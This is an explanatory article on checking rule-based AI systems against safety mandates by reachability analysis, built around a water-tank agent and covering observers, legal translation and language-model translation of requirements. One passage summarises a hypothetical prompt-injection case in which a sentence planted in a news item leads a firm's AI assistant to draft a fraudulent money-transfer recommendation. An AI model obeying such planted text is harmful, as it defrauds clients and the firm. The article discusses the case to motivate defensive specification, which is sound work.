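# Checking by reachability analysis that a rule-based AI system obeys a safety mandate

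## The mandate, the rules and the states they can reach

Reachability analysis works out every state a system can get into, given where it starts and how it can change from one moment to the next. Engineers use it to check requirements that something must never happen. A safety mandate is a requirement of this kind that a regulator, customer or designer imposes on an AI system. To check it, engineers specify the states the mandate forbids and compute the states the system's rules can lead to. If any state is in both sets, the rules violate the mandate, and the checker can usually produce a run of the system that ends in a forbidden state.

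### Rule-based systems

A rule-based AI system chooses its actions by applying if-then rules that people have written, whereas a neural network passes its input through many learned numbers. An expert system combines many such rules, which specialists and programmers work out together, to give advice in a narrow field. One expert system, ONCOCIN, advised physicians at Stanford's oncology clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) prints one of ONCOCIN's rules in full. For every drug in two chemotherapy combinations, the rule sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous dose if the patient is starting the first treatment cycle after an aborted cycle and the blood counts give no reason to lower the dose.

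Other rule-based systems act in the world as well as advising. A belief-desire-intention agent stores facts it treats as true (beliefs), goals (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Each of its rules lists the steps to carry out when a certain event occurs and certain beliefs hold. An explicit workflow is a simpler system, a chart of steps with conditions on the arrows between them. For example, a refund assistant's workflow might require it to find the order before issuing a payment, whatever the customer types.

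It is less clear whether all of this legally counts as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm post on the European Union's definition, interprets the Commission as including expert systems but excluding systems that use only "basic" rules, and finds the reasoning for this distinction hard to follow. The check works the same way whether or not a system meets the definition.

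### A tank with a valve

An imaginary water tank, made up for this text, will serve as the example throughout. A rule-based agent runs the tank's inlet valve. The water level is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step the agent reads the level and applies one of these rules:

- at level 3 or less, open the valve;
- at level 7 or more, close the valve;
- at any other level, leave the valve as it is.

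The water level then rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open, and falls by 1 if it is closed. The agent has no control over whether the rise is 1 or 2. The tank starts at level 5 with the valve closed. The mandate is that the level never exceeds 8.

### Why testing cannot establish "never"

Testing the rules by running them can miss the highest level the water can reach. Suppose a tester tries the two extremes. If the water always rises by 1, the level drops from 5 to 3, climbs one unit at a time to 7, and the agent closes the valve. If it always rises by 2, the level goes from 3 to 5 to 7, and the agent closes the valve again. Both runs peak at 7, but a rise of 1 followed by two rises of 2 takes the water from 3 to 4, then 6, then 8. The mandate allows 8, but if the limit had been 7, neither test would have shown that the rules can break it.

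Running more tests helps less than one would hope. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), Dijkstra considered testing a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible set of tests covers a negligible share of the cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Builders of expert systems came to the same view from experience. Suwa and colleagues wrote that one can rarely guarantee that a rule base is fully debugged, even after hundreds of test runs.

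The maxim has an exception, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. If the possible inputs are few enough to try every one, passing every test is a proof. The tank's tester can't use this exception because the agent faces a whole sequence of rises and falls. Each step with the valve open can go two ways, so twenty such steps allow about a million histories, and the process has no last step. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) makes the same point about programs whose parts run side by side, which have too many possible execution sequences for anyone to test them all.

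Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For the tank, this means examining the rules, which can be read, rather than sampling the behaviour they produce.

### States, steps and the test

A *state* gives the value, at one moment, of every variable in the model of the agent and its surroundings. For the tank, these variables are the water level and the valve position. Both are needed because, at level 5, how the level changes next depends on whether the valve is open. Eleven levels and two valve positions make 22 states, and the starting state is (5, closed).

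A *transition system* consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, and the steps that lead from one state to another. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls this a state machine and adds a formula for the steps that must eventually happen. That formula is not needed to check that something never happens.

In the tank, one step covers the agent's decision and the water's response. The only step from (5, closed) is to (4, closed). There are two possible steps from (4, open), to (5, open) and to (6, open), because the water may rise by 1 or 2. Both possibilities are part of the *environment model*, the part of the transition system that describes how the world may respond to the agent. The model includes no probabilities for the two rises, so the check makes no distinction between rare and common sequences of rises.

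The *reachable set*, R, holds every state that some sequence of allowed steps can reach from a starting state. Write I for the set of starting states and Post(X) for the set of states one step away from some state in X. Then

R = I ∪ Post(I) ∪ Post(Post(I)) ∪ …

The *unsafe region*, U, is the set of states that the mandate forbids. Here it has four members, levels 9 and 10 with the valve in either position. The rules pass if R and U share no state:

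R ∩ U = ∅

If R and the unsafe region share a state, then by the definition of R some run leads from a starting state into that region. Such a run is a *counterexample*, which the designer can examine. For the tank, it would be a list of levels and valve positions ending at level 9 or 10.

This is how a finite computation can check that something never happens. The tank has infinitely many possible runs, and some never end, but they all move among the same 22 states. Once the checker has found every state that a run can reach, it has covered every run. Most real systems have too many states to list on a page, or infinitely many, and much of the skill in reachability analysis lies in handling such systems.

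### Mandate, rule specification, implementation

Three different texts are easily confused in discussions of such checks. The *mandate* is the requirement that the level never exceed 8. The *rule specification* is the written set of rules for what the agent does in each situation, in this case the three lines about opening and closing the valve. The *implementation* is the program that runs on the controller. The check described so far compares the rule specification, together with the environment model, against the mandate. When the check fails, the designer has to change the rule specification.

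The implementation can still differ from the rules. If a programmer types "greater than 7" where the rule has "7 or more", an open valve at level 7 stays open, contrary to the rules as written, and the water may rise by 2 to level 9. Lamport's retrospective makes a similar distinction for a different reason. An algorithm, Lamport writes, "is not a program"; it is an abstract description that many programs can implement, and one reasons about the description because it is simpler. Whether a given program implements that description is a separate question.

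Readers who go on to the technical literature may be confused by the word "specification". In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about systems, it very often means the requirement. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis use it that way in *Model Checking* (2009), where a model of the system either satisfies the specification or doesn't. Their specification is what we have called the mandate, and the rules are part of their model.

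### Which requirements fit the test

Some requirements can't be expressed as a forbidden set of states. Lamport divided correctness properties into safety properties, which state that something will not happen ("the level never exceeds 8"), and liveness properties, which state that something must happen ("the agent eventually opens the valve").

Lamport made safety precise in 1984. Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), and gave a slightly different definition of safety. They treat a property as the set of infinite runs that comply with it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. Formally, every run σ outside P has a finite opening stretch α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β. For example, once the water has stood at 9, nothing that happens later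 undoes the breach. P is a liveness property if every finite stretch α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. For example, a valve that has stayed shut for a thousand steps might still open on the next, so no finite run can show that the system has violated a requirement to open it eventually.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "the valve stays closed until the level has fallen to 3, and the level does fall to 3", the first half is safety and the second is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P can be split into a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P. It may allow some runs that P excludes, and the liveness property excludes exactly those runs.

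The test on R and U checks safety properties. Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property, since "the valve opens within 20 steps" has a definite moment of failure. The test also covers a mandate about the past, such as "never open the valve twice without closing it in between", if the model includes an observer, a small automaton that records the history. As Lamport notes, extra variables can turn any safety property into a condition on single states.

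### Sound checkers and sets that are too large

When R is too big to compute exactly, a checker can use an *over-approximation* R′, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Because R lies inside R′, if R′ and U share no state, then R and U share none either, and the rules pass.

An overlap is harder to interpret. Suppose a rough calculation for the tank gave "any level from 0 to 9". That set overlaps the unsafe region at 9, but the designer can't tell from the overlap alone whether the water can reach 9 or the calculation was too rough. A violation that appears only because the model or the computed set is too coarse is a *spurious counterexample*. Someone has to rule it out, by a finer computation or by trying to replay the run.

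A checker is *sound* if it never passes a model that can reach the unsafe region. An over-approximating checker is sound, but it raises some false alarms. A checker that rejected every model would also be sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful. An unsound checker may still be good at finding bugs, but its "pass" is no stronger evidence of safety than passing a round of tests. Soundness also applies only to the model. If real water can rise by 3 but the model only includes rises of 1 and 2, a sound checker will miss any unsafe state that only a rise of 3 can reach.

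### Where the method comes from

The worked example in Lamport's 1977 paper resembles the tank. One process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. Lamport proved by hand that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. His proof used a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so he did not need to list any states. A year later Gregor von Bochmann used reachability analysis on communication protocols. In his analysis each party is a small machine, and a global state combines the states of the parties with the messages in transit. The analyst checks every global state for faults such as a deadlock, in which each party waits for a message that nobody has sent. In the early 1980s Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently proposed model checking, which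 automates the search and accepts requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for terms such as "always" and "eventually". Emerson and colleagues recall that the first reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest, and that many thought the method could not work well in practice. Chip makers now use it routinely, and a recent research programme, guaranteed safe AI, aims to apply the same scheme to far more capable AI systems.

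Over the same years, expert-system builders developed checks for other kinds of fault. A program by Suwa and colleagues gathered the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and tabulated every combination of their conditions. In their example, seven rules set the dose of one drug based on three conditions, which give eight combinations. The program found one combination where two rules gave different doses, one where two rules duplicated each other, and two that no rule covered. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, which describes a Lockheed tool from later in the decade, adds unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules to the list of faults. Such checks catch real mistakes, but a table of this kind covers one decision at a time and does not show where a sequence of decisions leads. If the tank's closing threshold is moved from 7 to 9,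 each level still has exactly one rule, so the table shows no fault, but the water can now go from 8 to 10 in a single step.

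## Writing a mandate as a set of forbidden states

Regulators and customers write mandates in ordinary sentences, but the check requires a set U of forbidden states. Somebody has to translate the mandate into U, and the check can't verify that translation. If U leaves out a state that the mandate forbids, rules that lead to that state can still pass.

### From a sentence to a predicate

Engineers usually write U as a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false in each state. For the tank, "the level never exceeds 8" becomes

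U = {(level, valve) : level > 8}

This translation is easy because the sentence sets a numerical limit on a variable already in the model. Changing it to "Stay below 8" would add level 8 to U, and the rules would then fail because the water can reach 8. Translation is harder if the gauge can be off by one, because the model then needs separate variables for the true level and the reading, and the engineer has to find out which one the mandate concerns. It is also harder if level 8 stands for any height from 80 to 90 centimetres and the contract sets the limit at 85. Level 8 then covers both permitted and forbidden heights, and the cautious choice is to forbid it.

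Exceptions add variables to the model. Suppose the customer allows higher levels while someone is cleaning the tank. The predicate becomes "level above 8 and no cleaning under way", so the model needs a variable for whether cleaning is under way. If the rules let the agent switch to cleaning mode by itself, it can fill the tank to the top without entering U.

Laws need much more of this work. In a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked through a rule of the German road traffic act that drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. They picked out the terms that needed a definition, among them "vehicle", "preceding", "generally" and "large enough", and lawyers defined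 each in simpler terms. A large enough distance depends on the stopping distance, which depends on speed, reaction time and braking distance, and these in turn depend on tyres, road surface and weather. The team stopped when it reached terms for things it could assume a car's sensors would detect.

Even those terms can mean different things to engineers and lawyers. If an engineer trains a car's vision system only on vehicles with wheels, but a lawyer's definition of a vehicle is broader, the car may break the law near a rail vehicle.

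The law often gives no number. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) turns articles of Chinese traffic law into formulas. Under one formula, a car may cross into the lane on its right only if its indicator has been on for at least 3 seconds or the gap exceeds a safe distance. Experts or traffic statistics supply such thresholds, so part of the mandate the checker uses comes from them.

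### Observers for mandates about the past

Some mandates depend on what happened earlier. For example, a refund assistant might have to obey the mandate "no refund before the return is recorded". Its workflow has four stages: looking up the order, order found, return logged, and refund paid. For regular customers, the designer has added a shortcut from "order found" straight to "refund paid". Because the stage "refund paid" doesn't show whether the return was logged first, putting it in U would forbid every refund, and leaving it out would allow the shortcut.

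An observer adds the missing history. Here it needs three states and starts in *no return*. Each event in the workflow moves it as follows:

| Observer state | Log return | Issue refund | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *no return* | *returned* | *violated* | *no return* |
| *returned* | *returned* | *returned* | *returned* |
| *violated* | *violated* | *violated* | *violated* |

The table needs an entry for every event. If the observer had no transition for "issue refund", it would block that step in the combined model, and the checker would miss the violation. The observer can never leave the *violated* state, because a safety violation, as Alpern and Schneider define it, cannot be undone by later events.

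Engineers then combine the observer with the model. A state of this *product* is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the model and q a state of the observer. If the model can go from s to s′ through an event a, the product can go from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, a)), where δ(q, a) is the table's entry for q and a. The mandate is now an ordinary set of forbidden states:

U = {(s, q) : q = *violated*}

Four stages and three observer states make twelve pairs, and the assistant can reach five of them. The normal path runs through (looking up, *no return*), (order found, *no return*), (return logged, *returned*) and (refund paid, *returned*). The shortcut leads from (order found, *no return*) to (refund paid, *violated*), which is in U, so the rules fail the check. "Refund paid" now appears in two reachable states, one allowed and one forbidden. The translation is exact because each run of the model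 matches exactly one run of the product, which reaches *violated* exactly when the original run breaks the mandate.

Filling in the table also makes the designer decide cases that the sentence doesn't cover. The current table permits any number of refunds after one return. To allow only one refund per return, the designer can change a single entry so that a refund takes the observer from *returned* back to *no return*. But a customer who sends back two items before getting any money would then be entitled to only one refund. To handle this case correctly, the observer has to count the returns still awaiting a refund, and with finitely many states it can count only up to a limit that the designer chooses.

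### Deadlines as counters

The same construction handles a duty to act if the duty has a deadline. Suppose the tank's owner wants a closed valve to open again eventually, and the engineer tightens this to "within k steps of closing". The observer is then a counter c that is 0 while the valve is open, becomes 1 in the state where the valve closes, and rises by 1 with every further step that the valve stays closed. The unsafe region is c > k. The counter can stop at k + 1, since the run has failed by then, so the product has at most 22 × (k + 2) states.

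The tank's rules keep the valve closed longest after the water has reached 8. The agent closes the valve, the level falls through 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the agent opens the valve on the next step. The counter reaches 5, so the rules meet a deadline of 5 steps but fail one of 4.

Choosing k is a policy decision. Rules that reopened the valve after 6 steps would fail the version with k = 5, even though they satisfy the owner's original wish. The designer also has to know how long a step lasts to convert a deadline in minutes into a value of k.

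### Mandates that no set of states captures

If a duty to act has no deadline, no finite run can break it, so the engineer has no forbidden states to put into U. In a finite model, a checker can instead search for a loop that a run could repeat forever without the valve opening, but that is a different computation from comparing R with U.

A secrecy mandate can't be written directly as a set of forbidden states, because no single run shows a breach. Suppose the refund assistant must not let customers find out whether they are on a fraud watch list. The reply "your refund will take ten days" reveals this if only listed customers get it, but not if everyone does. Checking for a leak therefore requires comparing two runs in which the customers write the same messages and only the watch list differs. Engineers can sometimes express this comparison as a set of forbidden states by running two copies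 of the model side by side on the same messages and forbidding every pair of states in which the replies differ. This squares the number of states, and it catches only differences that the model includes, so a model without time will miss a leak in which listed customers get the same reply a minute later.

Limits on probability can't be written as a set of forbidden states either. If a mandate allows at most one refund in a thousand to go to the wrong account, a single wrong payment doesn't show that the system violates it. Without probabilities in the model, the check can only establish the stricter requirement that no refund ever goes to the wrong account.

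Some mandates also use words such as "reasonable" and "generally", which leave some states without a clear answer. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote each rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. For the distance rule, lawyers could name some of the exceptions that "generally" allows, such as driving in a convoy, but not all. The violation version therefore applies only outside convoys and at speeds above 10 metres per second, where an exception is unlikely. If two cars drive too close together below that speed and outside a convoy, neither version applies, and the case is left undecided.

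When a mandate contains a vague word, an engineer can define two unsafe regions. The larger one contains every state that isn't clearly lawful, so a system that can't reach it complies on any reading of the word. The smaller one contains only clear breaches, so a system that can reach it fails on any reading. If the system can reach the larger region but not the smaller one, a person has to judge whether it complies.

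A set of forbidden states also doesn't distinguish minor breaches from serious ones, so levels 9 and 10 of the tank are equally forbidden. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that score each run by how badly it breaks them, with 0 for full compliance. It uses these scores to train a driving system's object detector to avoid the worst mistakes. To use such a rule in a reachability check, one has to pick a score above which a run counts as a breach.

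### Forbidden lists and full specifications

People who list forbidden states will leave some out. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker plants a sentence in a news item telling AI assistants to recommend an urgent money transfer to a certain account. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft, and a busy manager sends it. Nobody had written a rule against turning news content into recommendations, which would have stopped the attack and which a machine could have enforced.

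The alternative is to specify everything the system is allowed to do. The essay *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that such a specification also rules out attacks that nobody listed. Its example is an online service that adds positive numbers. Suppose engineers have proved that the service always returns the correct sum. If an attacker could run their own code on it, they could make it return zero, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore rules out this vulnerability, even though the specification doesn't mention hacking. A much weaker specification, that the service returns only positive numbers, would also rule it out, since zero is not positive.

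The weaker version shows that the argument doesn't need a complete specification. Proving any requirement that someone in full control could break is enough to exclude a full takeover, and a list of forbidden states can include such a requirement. A full specification also protects against partial interference. If an attacker could only make the service answer 7 to every request, the service would still return positive numbers but would no longer return correct sums.

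Either way, the proof has to cover the program as it runs. Checking the tank's three rules doesn't protect against someone breaking into the controller, because the model has no step for a break-in. The essay also concedes that specifications can overlook a whole dimension of behaviour, such as secrets leaking through the timing of replies, and that nobody can prove in advance that a learned component won't surprise its makers.

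A full specification can also be useless for checking a rule-based agent. Specifying what the tank's valve should do at every level would repeat the three rules, and checking the rules against a copy of themselves would find no faults. A mandate is worth checking because it is much shorter than the rules and comes from someone who cares about the result. However, useless rules can satisfy a mandate. For example, an agent that never opens the valve will never let the level exceed 8, but it will leave the tank empty.

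Full specifications contain mistakes as well. The newsletter Computer Things discusses a collection of programs that pad text to a given width, each with a formal proof of correctness. According to a critic, most of them still have bugs. One adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter that carries several marks, because what a reader sees as one character can be several in the computer's encoding. The proof is valid, but its definition of "correct" differs from the reader's. Security software can have the same problem. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the company Cryspen's formally verified cryptography library and attributes two of them to the mathematical specification. It was written during a public quarrel with Cryspen.

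### Translating real rulebooks by hand

Westhofen and colleagues went beyond the distance rule. Working with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they found over 160 rules in the German act that matter for motorway driving. They formalized 111 of them, and most of the rest only define terms. The formal rules use more than 600 terms, half of which the team treated as things a sensor can observe. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, about half of them because the law is vague, but these terms left 38 percent of the formalized rules incomplete. The team built observers by hand for 26 rules and tested them on simulated drives that obeyed or broke the rule. They concluded from this work that a formal version will never match lawyers' judgement in every case.

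Other papers have covered smaller areas. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) writes rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluates them on recorded traffic. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes writing each traffic rule as an automaton with clocks and running several side by side, which would expose conflicting rules.

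How a regulator writes its guidance greatly affects how easy it is to formalize. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) notes that researchers have formalized rules for human drivers and pilots and proved that autonomous systems obey some or all of them. The British nuclear regulator's guides were much harder to use, because they mostly describe good practice instead of prescribing what an operator must do.

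The EU AI Act is harder to write as forbidden states than a highway code. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) identifies, besides plain duties and prohibitions, exceptions, conditions about time, vague terms such as "strictly necessary", duties that depend on what someone believes, and duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. Article 20 combines several of these. A provider who has reason to consider that a high-risk system already on the market doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. To write this as a set of states, an engineer would need a variable for what the provider has reason to believe, a counter that starts when that variable becomes true, and a numerical time limit for "immediately".

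Lawniczak and Benzmüller used logics of obligation instead. The best-known one produces contradictions when applied to duties that follow a breach, but a richer one handled the examples they chose. They encoded the prohibited practices of Article 5 and several duties that follow a breach, and automated provers drew the right conclusions from them. They had less success with duties that fall on one particular party, such as an importer. In one logic for these duties, the software couldn't find an example to confirm that the logic was free of contradictions. They have not yet covered time, beliefs, exceptions or vague terms.

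Engineers who write their own requirements can avoid some of these difficulties by using restricted language. In FRET, a NASA tool, they fill in a sentence template with slots for the mode of operation, condition, component, timing and response. The tool then translates the sentence into temporal logic. The requirement "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0" directly defines U as the set of states where the battery is at or below 0.

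*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects that used FRET. For an aircraft engine controller, the manufacturer supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English, which grew to 42 after discussions with its engineers and a study of 20 test cases. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, the team turned requirements into small automata that monitored the running system, much like the observer above. These automata exposed mistakes in the requirements.

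FRET has no way to write "for every sensor", so the engine team had to rely on a naming convention. If an engineer leaves the timing slot empty, FRET defaults to "eventually". In the robot arm project, 17 of the 20 requirements had that timing and three had "always", so most would need a deadline before anyone could test them against a set of reachable states.

### Translation by language models

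Translating a mandate by hand is slow, and for several years researchers have tried to use language models to do it. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy-to-Tests, a system that turns policy documents into structured rules, with separate fields for who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Language models draft each rule, check it for gaps and repair it in separate passes. The system produced 51 distinct rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, but a model judged that only a third of them had an objective pass-or-fail test. For the US health privacy rule, the share was 86 percent.

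To evaluate the rules, two people independently extracted rules from the same texts, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The system found at least one rule in 55 percent of the AI Act passages where the reviewers had found any, and in 71 to 76 percent for the other three documents. The contents of the rules matched less well, with similarity between the system's fields and the human ones averaging 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the rules closely match human work. Typical failures were lost qualifiers, exceptions inside exceptions, unclear timing, and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall". Imperfect rules can still help. When the team added three of the health privacy rules to an assistant as output filters, violations on 60 test prompts fell from 34 to 5 percent, as judged by a language model.

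A reachability check needs a mandate written more exactly than structured text. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, the newest from late 2025, translate each of 15 software requirements into linear temporal logic five times, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. The best model was right 83 percent of the time on a single try and the worst 63 percent, so about a quarter of the formulas were wrong.

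Only 17 percent of the formulas were correct for one requirement, which allows a manual override except under two special operating conditions. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but put no constraint on the system when one of them did. An engineer who built U from that formula would leave out the states the exception was meant to forbid. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true while the system violated the requirement. Such errors are worse for safety than overly strict formulas because they let a system pass when it should fail, whereas someone will look into a rejection caused by an overly strict formula.

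Formulas like these can be well formed and still misstate the requirement. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a purpose-built translator produced well-formed formulas 94 percent of the time but matched the meaning of the reference formula only 28 percent of the time. General models from 2024 did worse on the same test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found a similar gap on 112 aerospace requirements, where GPT-4o identified 98.5 percent of the basic statements but often combined them incorrectly. One of its formulas required an output to be set the moment the system entered a mode, which the original requirement did not demand.

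Newer models do much better, at least on text that already reads like a procedure. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had current models translate US tax forms and their instructions into programs in Lean, a language that also supports formal proof, and compared the programs' results with tax returns prepared by accountants. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6's program got 95 percent of the returns entirely right at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5's got 52.5 percent. GPT-6's program reached 100 percent after rounds of repair against a separate set of worked returns. But the accountants' returns exercise only about 73 percent of the branches in the tax rules, so a perfect score leaves some rules untested.

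Han and colleagues randomly sampled 50 entries from Opus 5.5's translation and had an AI coding agent either prove each one equivalent to a reference program or find an input on which the two differed. The agent proved 43 equivalent. The researchers traced six of the other seven to errors by the model and one to an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

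A new mandate usually has no reference program to compare with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the problem circular because verifying a translation automatically already requires a correct formal version. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) attributes this to the fact that only the user knows which behaviour the sentence was meant to allow. The useful remedies therefore involve the user. In one set of results reported in the survey, translations into temporal logic were right 86 percent of the time when the system could ask the user to clear up ambiguities, and 44 percent when it couldn't.

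Software can still do part of the reviewing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates policies for AI agents into logical rules, recommends checking that every requirement in the original policy has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions and for surprising conditions under which they permit an action. The first check would catch an omitted requirement but not the faulty override formula, because the override requirement did have a formula. To notice that mistake, someone would have to pick a state in which the override was on during one of the special conditions and see that the state was missing from U.

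## Turning rules and code into a model that can be checked

Engineers need a transition system to compute the set of reachable states, which they then compare with the set of forbidden states. Written rules alone don't define a transition system. They specify what the agent does under certain conditions, but they often leave open which rule goes first when several apply, and they leave out how the agent's surroundings respond. Whoever builds the model has to fill in both, and those choices can change whether the system passes the check.

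### How a rule engine runs

The program that applies the rules, the *rule engine*, works in a cycle. As Rakib (2011) explains in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, the engine keeps its facts in a *working memory* and begins each cycle by comparing the conditions of every rule with those facts. The rules whose conditions hold form the *conflict set*. The engine selects one or more rules from this set and carries out their actions, which can add facts, delete facts or send messages. It then compares every rule with the facts again, because these changes may have enabled some rules and disabled others.

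Engineers turn this cycle into a transition system by defining each state as the contents of the working memory and anything the model tracks outside the engine. Each selection the engine could make in a state becomes a transition to the state that the selected action produces.

The model therefore depends on the engine's *conflict resolution strategy*, its method of choosing which matching rule to fire. Rakib's verification tool, TVRBA, supports five strategies. The simplest fires the rule that the designer gave the highest priority number. The other four break ties in priority by choosing the rule that matched the newest facts, the oldest facts, the most conditions or the fewest conditions. If rules are still tied, the tool allows any of them.

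The tank's agent needs no strategy for choosing between rules, because exactly one of its three rules applies at each level. Suppose the owner adds a fourth rule: at level 7 or less, if someone has asked for water, open the valve. At level 7 with a request pending, both this rule and the closing rule apply. If the engine picks the rule with more conditions, it will open the valve, and the water may rise by 2 to level 9, which the mandate forbids. Picking the rule with fewer conditions will close the valve and keep the level from ever exceeding 8. Whether the four rules satisfy the mandate therefore depends on the engine's strategy, which the rules don't specify.

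### When the firing order is unknown

If the designer doesn't know how the engine selects among matching rules, the cautious choice is to model them as firing in any order, with a separate transition for each rule in the conflict set. For the tank with four rules, one transition from level 7 leads to 9, so the checker rejects the rules.

If the model passes under "any order", the rules are safe under every strategy that fires one rule per cycle, because a strategy can only remove transitions and so can't make new states reachable. A rejection may not apply to the real engine. If that engine always gives the closing rule priority, the run to level 9 is a spurious counterexample, and adding the strategy to the model removes it.

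If an engine fires the whole conflict set at once, its model needs a transition for the joint firing, because transitions that fire one rule at a time, in any order, can miss states the engine reaches. For example, two rules might each pay out 10 euros if a budget has at least 10 euros left. An engine that fires one rule and then matches again never overdraws the budget, but one that matches both rules when 10 euros are left, and then fires both, takes it to minus 10.

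Letting the rules fire in any order can also make the model enormous. Rakib used an artificial problem with 8 starting facts and 7 rules. Each rule combines two facts into a new one, until a single fact remains. The engine passes through 8 states if it fires the rules in a fixed order, but can reach 26 if it may fire them in any order. Doubling the number of starting facts roughly squares the number of states, because any state of one half of the problem can occur with any state of the other half. With 32 starting facts there are 458,330 reachable states, and with 128 there are about 4.4 × 10²².

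Mocha, an existing model checker, took 6,472 seconds to check the version with 128 facts, the largest single-agent version that Rakib could check with it. TVRBA, with a fixed priority for each rule, checked 128 facts in 1 second and 2,048 facts in 13,252 seconds. The two tools differ in other ways, so the fixed priorities may not explain the whole improvement. The faster result also holds only for an engine that uses those priorities.

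### The environment model

In the tank's original environment model, the agent always reads the current level. Suppose instead that the sensor is slow and the agent acts on the level from one step earlier. The rules stay the same, and the first reading is 5:

| Level | Reading | Agent's action | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | leaves the valve closed | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | leaves the valve closed | 3 |
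| 3 | 4 | leaves the valve closed | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | opens the valve | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | keeps the valve open | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | leaves the valve open | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | leaves the valve open | 10 |

When the agent reads the previous water level instead of the current one, the water reaches level 10, two above the limit, even though the agent follows its rules exactly. With a current reading, the same rules keep the level at 8 or below. The engineer can represent the delay simply by adding the previous level to the state, which raises the number of possible states from 22 to 242. The difficulty is knowing that the delay exists, because the checker's result applies only to the rules in the environment the engineer assumed.

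An environment model can also allow too many behaviors. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes a counterexample in which a measured value falls from above 10 to below 8 within a single processing cycle. Pakonen calls such a jump highly unlikely in the plant for which the control logic was written. An engineer could remove the counterexample by limiting how fast the value changes in the model, but the verdict would then depend on that limit being right. Leaving the jump in the model produces a false alarm at worst, while excluding a jump that can happen may let unsafe rules pass.

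In a system of several agents, the other agents are part of the environment too. TVRBA lets the designer replace some of them with assumptions about their behaviour, such as "answers every query within n steps". Rakib tried this on an agent that plans journeys on the London Underground. The model included the planner's rules, covering 6 stations and 3 lines, but used assumptions in place of the passengers and a service that reports engineering works. With two passengers, the check took 39 seconds and showed that both received a route within 21 steps. With five, it took 530 seconds and the limit rose to 33 steps.

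Rakib's other realistic example was a home health monitor. Rules on a computer in the patient's home turn blood pressure and heart rate into an alarm level, and a central planner decides whom to contact. If the alarm level is medium and both the doctor and the nurse reply that they are busy, the planner must contact the emergency operator within a set number of steps. The rules met a limit of 3 steps, and checking this took 72 seconds for one patient and 165 seconds for two. For any shorter limit, the tool returned a counterexample. These guarantees no longer hold if a real sensor or service takes longer to respond than promised.

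### Models written by hand

The most direct way to get a model is to translate the rules into the input language of a model checker. *Verification of Confliction and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking* (Pira, Miralvand and Soltani, 2014) does this with UPPAAL, a tool designed for systems with timing constraints. Its example has five rules about five propositions, each true, false or unknown. The model has a location for each rule and can enter that location only when the rule's conditions hold. At the start, one proposition is true and the others are unknown.

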